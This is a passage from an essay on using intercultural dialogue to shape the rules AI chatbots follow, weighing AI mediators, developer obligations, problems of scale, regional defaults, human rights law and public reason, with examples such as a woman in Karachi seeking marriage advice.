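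OpenAI came close to this circularity in 2025, when it used its own models to compare the Model Spec with the public's preferences and to help draft changes.

Human mediators have norms too, and people don't conclude from this that mediation is impossible. Participants can also reject a draft, as they could in the British experiments. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant relationship. That is reasonable evidence against a simple political slant. But the test only placed statements on a line from "agree" to "disagree", so it would not detect a bias in which reasons the machine includes.

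An AI mediator differs from a human one mainly in two ways. First, a single biased model could tilt thousands of meetings in the same direction, where a biased human would spoil one, and the agreement among those meetings could be mistaken for independent confirmation. Second, a developer that mediates a dispute about its own product is also a party to that dispute. Barry raised a similar objection to Parekh's procedure, though he was not writing about machines.

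### Possible remedies

A convener could use several mediators from different developers. This would help if their biases differed, but nearly all of the 21 models Meta's researchers tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values in English. Letting models argue with each other may make the bias worse. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) reports that when AI agents representing different cultures debated, the less-represented cultures often gave way to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) values. Its negotiation method is meant to correct this, but the parties are still simulated. It would be safer to have each mediator write a separate draft and let people choose between them. If mediators trained on different principles led similar groups to the same conclusion, there would be less reason to worry that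 the mediators' training had shaped it.

Checks in participants' own languages are necessary but, as the Latin American result shows, not sufficient. The Brazilians used Portuguese and still found the chatbot ignorant. A useful check would have native speakers judge whether a statement expresses what they meant, with results reported separately for each language. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people how the machine predicts they will vote and letting them correct it, which would help here. The grandmother could then see that the machine had wrongly predicted she would support the compromise.

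The evidence is strongest for human review. In the American test of summaries, the scores from general-purpose models never correlated with people's own scores at more than 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A smaller model trained on human judgments reached about 0.48, which still makes it a poor substitute for people. In the Israeli and Palestinian process, a group with members from all sides approved the questions, experts reviewed the machine's wording, and participants had the final vote.

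Human review brings back some of the cost that AI was supposed to remove, and someone still has to choose the reviewers. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews OpenAI's ten grants and suggests that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry. An outside body could both choose the reviewers and run the mediator, so that the developer would at least not be judging its own rules. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, leave open who should train and deploy such a system.

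## What dialogue would require of AI developers, and how much it could decide

Even with an independent mediator, someone else would have to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The table compares how earlier dialogues handled these decisions.

| | Who convened? | Who spoke, and for whom? | What was open to revision? | Who or what decided? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
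| Parekh's procedure, in theory | Nobody in particular | The minority's spokesmen and the majority | The practice and the values it offends | Agreement or, failing that, operative public values | No limit |
| Workshops on *The Satanic Verses* | Commission for Racial Equality | Invited participants, some for their faiths | Ideas about blasphemy and free speech | Nobody, though Parliament later changed the law | Three workshops, then 18 years |
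| Universal Declaration | United Nations | Delegates, for their governments | Every clause of the draft | A vote of 58 member states | Nearly two years |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO | Experts, then government negotiators | Every sentence of the draft | Member states | Two years |
| Israeli and Palestinian dialogues | The organizers, with a group from all sides | Over 100 peacebuilders, for themselves | The wording of joint statements | Participants' votes | About four months |
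| Meta's 2023 forum | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries, for themselves | Participants' opinions on 38 proposals | Nobody, as Meta could ignore the results | A weekend |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, for themselves | Parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal review | 5 to 20 requests per person |

Governments were the only participants who could change an official text themselves. The peacebuilders also made a decision, but only about what they would jointly say to others. None of these cases involved members of the public discussing the convener's own rules and reaching a decision that the convener had to follow.

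### Five requirements

Neither Parekh nor Dallmayr said what an AI developer should do, so the requirements in this section are inferences from their work. Others have made related proposals for AI. *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023) draws on the philosopher Richard Evanoff, who holds that people from different cultures negotiate the norms that govern relations between them. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, cites Parekh only in passing but comes closer to his view. Younas wants traditions to shape the principles "from the outset" rather than be treated as "data points" for somebody else's framework.

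Younas supports this with a database of more than 100 AI ethics documents from governments, companies and other organizations. He finds themes such as fairness and transparency in many of them and concludes that cultures are already producing a shared ethics. The evidence is weak because many of the documents refer to or echo one another, as he notes, and people can copy a word without agreeing on what it means. He suggests that fairness might draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity together. If a user asks how to divide an inheritance between a brother who cared for their parents and a sister who moved abroad, those three ideas could give different answers. Younas offers only a general orientation, so a developer would need a more specific procedure.

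A developer would have to share control of the agenda. OpenAI chose the requests that people ranked in 2025, and Meta asked how AI agents should be proactive without asking whether they should be. Participants could elect a committee to set half of the questions, which the developer could not veto. The committee might ask whether a chatbot should give advice about marriage at all, a question that a product team is unlikely to suggest.

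The developer would also have to open its own premises to revision, as the majority must do with its values in Parekh's "bifocal" dialogue. One such premise is that an adult's own choice comes before her parents' wishes. Another is that an answer is neutral if it describes every view and endorses none. Some points can stay closed, such as refusing to help anyone make nerve gas. But the developer should list and explain those points beforehand, so that participants do not spend their time debating something it will not change.

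Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, would go further. She questions whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values, since technical skill does not equip them to interpret other cultures. She compares them to the anthropologists of 1920, who classified other peoples with great confidence and often worked for colonial governments. She would give affected communities the authority to interpret values. Her warning is fair, but those communities would still need representatives to speak for them.

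A developer should therefore include dissenters as well as spokesmen. In a 2023 conversation published by Modood and colleagues, the political theorist Colin Tyler warned that talk of culture tends to favour people who claim to speak for the "true" meaning of a faith, at the expense of other believers and nonbelievers. If a developer invites a council of clerics to discuss marriage advice, it should also invite women who refused the husbands their families chose. Some of these women may need to take part anonymously.

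When the developer refuses a proposal, it should give its reasons while participants can still answer them. OpenAI explained why it would not allow tailored political messages, but only after the study had ended. Some reasons will depend on evidence of misuse that the developer can't publish. An outside reviewer could examine that evidence and tell participants whether it supports the refusal.

Finally, the developer would have to reopen settled points. Gadamer thought that no interpretation is final, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for a "credible second look" at decisions through accessible challenges and impartial review. A developer could give each disputed rule a review date and bring it forward if enough affected people ask. However, people who have won a protection may then have to keep defending it. Women, for example, should not have to argue at each review that they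 count as equals. Parekh distinguishes the norms that dialogue presupposes from those it produces, and a developer could exempt the first kind from routine review.

A company could meet all five requirements and still make the final decision. Its legal responsibility for the product makes that decision hard to give away. But if it overruled people, it would have to do so in public, after hearing their replies.

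### People, questions and time

In a two-hour session with ten people, each person can speak for at most 12 minutes. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, so giving every user one session would take 90 million sessions. If each facilitator ran two sessions a day for 220 days a year, OpenAI would need about 200,000 facilitators to finish within a year. One person would need more than 20,000 years to listen to all the sessions, even without breaks.

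A sample of 1,000 people needs only 100 sessions, and one person could listen to all 200 hours in five working weeks. Each participant would represent 900,000 users. That ratio could be reasonable, since each member of India's lower house represents more than 2.5 million people, but Indians elect their members, and users would not elect the participants. The number of users is a bigger problem for Dallmayr than for Parekh, because a representative can agree to a rule on other people's behalf but cannot come to understand another culture for them.

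The number of questions is a separate difficulty. If the world had only 20 traditions, and each pair met for two hours to discuss one question, the 190 meetings would take 380 hours. Fifty questions would take 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one team. A single two-hour meeting of all 20 on each question would be much quicker, but each tradition would get only six minutes to speak. In either case, one person would have to speak for Islam or Hinduism, which the requirement to admit dissenters is supposed to prevent.

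There are far more conflicts between values than there are traditions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. These values form almost 5.5 million pairs. The researchers sampled 150,000 pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. Of 300,000 such requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models tested. A panel that spent two hours on each of those would need about 70 years of full-time work.

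Most of these conflicts don't need an intercultural dialogue. In one of the requests, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. People may disagree about how far a chatbot should go along with this, but not mainly because of their cultures. Dialogue is most useful for the smaller number of priorities that affect many answers, such as how much weight to give parents.

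Deliberating on even a few questions takes a while. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens, considered five topics in about a year and a half and spent five weekends on abortion alone. At that rate, an assembly on AI behavior would deal with three or four questions a year, even if its members understood each other as easily as the Irish did.

AI development moves much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites a calculation by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research organization that ranks models on an index of capabilities, that the median stay at the top of the index has been about seven weeks since February 2024. At that pace, the top model would change about fifteen times in the roughly two years that the Universal Declaration and the UNESCO Recommendation each took.

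This comparison makes dialogue look slower than it needs to be. A developer can train several models on the same principles, and questions such as whether to marry against one's parents' wishes stay the same from one model to the next. A two-year dialogue about family advice would therefore still be useful when it ended. The delay matters more when a new product raises questions that nobody has discussed, such as what an AI agent may do with a user's money while she sleeps. UNESCO's members finished before ChatGPT appeared, so they could hardly have considered how a chatbot should advise hundreds of millions of people.

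The kind of understanding Dallmayr describes may take even longer. Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropologists live in a community for one to three years to learn what its practices mean to its members, and she admits that this is impractical for AI. So developers will have to answer many questions before dialogue about them is finished.

### Why Parekh's fallback rule does not work globally

Parekh's fallback rule lets a society's operative public values prevail, but it works only where most members recognize the same constitution, courts and civic norms. Users in Karachi and Copenhagen use the same product but have no common legislature or courts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that particular political communities produce legal legitimacy through their own institutions, so no single design can win recognition everywhere.

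In the 2023 conversation, Uberoi said that citizens must be able to see themselves "collectively as a unit or a group" to act together, and may sometimes need to feel loyalty to one another. The users of a chatbot have no such feeling, and most of them will never know who else uses it.

The world may have a few public values, since every state has outlawed slavery in some form and nearly all belong to the United Nations, but these rarely cover the matters on which people would need a fallback rule. Parekh's reasons for his rule also don't apply to a developer. Few people would suffer moral and social disorientation if a company changed how its chatbot discusses weddings. His advice that immigrants defer to the society they have joined doesn't fit users either, because it is the product that has arrived in their societies.

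### Four substitutes

The simplest substitute for agreement is a provisional default set by the developer. If a dialogue about family advice ends without agreement, the company writes a rule and applies it until the next review. This is quick, and it is clear who is responsible. But the company is a party to the dispute, and a default can easily last for years because nobody has to defend it again. It should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer publishes new reasons for keeping it. The company would still not be impartial, but it would have to reconsider the question.

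Human rights law has a better claim to worldwide authority than any company does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using law to guide AI systems, partly because the public can, at least in principle, take part in democratic lawmaking, while few methods for training AI allow meaningful participation. This argument is about law in general and is weaker for treaties, which governments negotiate and may accept only in part. Pakistan joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1996 on condition that its own constitution came first, and the United States has never ratified the convention. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than companies, though a developer can choose to follow them.

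Human rights law settles part of the Karachi case. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses, so a system should never help a family force a marriage. But the woman who asks whether to marry against her parents' wishes already knows whom she wants to marry. Article 16 protects her decision, but it doesn't determine what she should do or how strongly a chatbot should remind her of what she may lose.

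A third possibility is for rules to vary by region. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, favour letting communities customize AI systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight and no single moral authority. This would suit Parekh's view that cultures may realize a shared value in different ways. In the 2023 conversation, he also said that a powerful capitalist economy tends to "flatten all differences", and that the state becomes very important when this happens. One set of AI defaults for the whole world is a plausible example of this flattening, though he was not discussing AI.

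Regional variation does not account for disagreement within a region. Laukkonen and colleagues want "individual users and communities" to decide what the system should pursue, but a woman in Karachi and her community may want opposite things. If the regional rule prevails, the people she is trying to resist, or a government that agrees with them, will decide what advice she gets. Offering versions that users can choose and leave would be safer, because a devout woman could ask for advice based on her faith and her sister could decline it. Parents may still control a daughter's phone, but the developer would at least not be enforcing their choice.

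Voting would produce a definite answer, but somebody first has to decide who votes. If each person has one vote, India and China have about a third of the total. If each country has one, a citizen of Iceland has as much weight as more than 3,000 Indians. If only users vote, the parents in Karachi may have no say, although the answer affects their family. A rule that every major group must approve, like the scoring in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, protects the groups that the organizers recognize, but it leaves undecided the most disputed questions, which are the ones that need a fallback rule. Barry's objection that the majority decides anyway also applies to voting, and this majority may know nothing about the people it outvotes.

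These substitutes would work better together than any would alone. Human rights law could set limits that no region or vote may override, and users could choose among versions within those limits. The developer's default would then apply only to people who had not chosen, and a vote could help decide which defaults to review first. Parekh might not recognize this as a fallback rule, since it has none of the authority of a society's own law, but the system still has to give some answer when a user in Karachi asks the question.

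### Interpretation after agreement

Even if a dialogue leads people from many traditions to agree that a chatbot should "respect both personal choice and family ties", somebody must still decide what this means for each request. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, explains this using Gadamer's view that people learn part of what a principle requires only by applying it to particular cases. Razeghi concludes that training a system on principles always includes some interpretation, whether or not anyone records it.

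Razeghi relies on an experiment by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They examined two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from a group at Peking University, in which people had compared pairs of AI answers. They took 21 principles from Anthropic's 2023 experiment and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. The principles reach consensus if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, conflict if two favour different answers, and are indifferent if none favours either.

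The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs of answers. In those cases, the person comparing the answers decides which principle takes priority. Buyl and colleagues measure how often each one does. If people choose the answer that respects personal choice in 70 of 100 conflicts with family ties, personal choice has a "supremacy" of 0.7 over family ties. Even if a dialogue gave the two principles equal weight, the people comparing answers during training could still favor one of them this strongly.

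People often went against the principles even when the principles agreed. They did so in 28.9 percent of consensus cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh because the people who compared the answers were not working from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles. It went against the consensus in less than 1 percent of cases itself, which is unsurprising because it had also judged what the consensus was.

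There is similar evidence about a document that developers actually use. In their stress test, Zhang and colleagues asked three AI models from different companies to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording. The requests were deliberately difficult, and judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones, but an intercultural dialogue would mostly concern difficult ones.

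Razeghi asks developers to record why one principle overrode another, let outsiders review those reasons, and treat alignment as a continuing dialogue. Courts do something similar when they publish judgments that later courts can follow or reject. But Buyl and colleagues point out that a judge's mistake affects one case at first, while a model can repeat its mistake in millions of conversations before anyone appeals.

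He also argues that reviewers should look at what the model itself writes. In OpenAI's 2025 study, people ranked four prepared responses, but the trained model may write one that was not among them. Razeghi calculates that the failure rate in the test can differ from the rate in real use by at most twice the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the prepared answers differ from the model's own. For scores between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 for an acceptable one, the difference cannot exceed the distance itself. If that distance is 0.3, a model that fails 5 percent of the time on prepared answers could fail up to 35 percent of the time in use.

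A developer could therefore keep a panel from the original dialogue and show it a sample of real answers every month, with users' permission and their names removed. The panel would see only a tiny fraction of conversations, but it could notice if "respect family ties" had come to mean "obey your parents" and say that it had not agreed to this.

### The case for keeping public reason

A defender of public reason can argue that the problem of scale favors their approach. If developers must answer millions of questions that no dialogue has considered, they need a standard they can apply without holding another dialogue. Public reason is such a standard, since an employee need only consider whether all reasonable users could accept the reasons for a rule. Users also know roughly what to expect. A Hindu in London and an atheist in Lagos can both predict that the system's general rules won't depend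 on a scripture they reject, regardless of who attends this year's forum.

Public reason also protects dissenters who cannot safely speak. For example, a man who has left Islam may live among people who think he should be punished for it. To be heard in a dialogue, he has to reveal himself or trust a stranger's promise of anonymity, and then persuade people who may despise him. If he fails, the rule may go against him. Public reason requires a rule that he could reasonably accept, even if he never takes part. Parekh's procedure protects him much less, because his community's spokesmen would probably not mention him.

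Dialogue theorists can reply that public reason is less predictable than it sounds, because "reasonable" needs interpretation as much as "respect family ties" does. A company's staff would interpret it by imagining people they have not met. They might easily imagine the man who left Islam, because his situation is familiar from Western news, but they may find it harder to imagine a widow in rural Senegal who values her place in a polygamous household. She too could be a dissenter from the developer's point of view. Public reason protects her only if somebody correctly guesses what she could accept, and asking her would be more reliable than guessing.

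They might add that public reason discourages some of the most persuasive arguments. A woman in Karachi may persuade her parents more easily by showing that Islamic law requires her consent than by talking about autonomy. This objection is weaker, because public reason limits how a developer justifies its rules, not what the system may say. Users of any faith could accept a rule that the system should help people argue from their own beliefs.

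The reply about imagination is good, but it doesn't remove the danger to the man who left Islam. Parekh wanted freedom of expression and equal rights as conditions of dialogue, so he could accept that some protections must not depend on who attends. The remaining dispute is how many rules should have this status. Public reason seems the better standard for rules that protect users from harm by others, such as a rule against helping a family find a convert who has fled. Dialogue is better suited to questions such as how much weight an AI should give to parents when it advises someone, where a mistake is easier to correct and an outsider's guess is less reliable.

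A dialogue theorist could still object that the developer drew the line between those two groups of rules, and that the line should also be open to challenge. That is reasonable, provided nobody can vote to remove a protection without the agreement of the people who rely on it. For the man who left Islam, this would mean finding a safe way to ask others in his position, since he may never come to a meeting.
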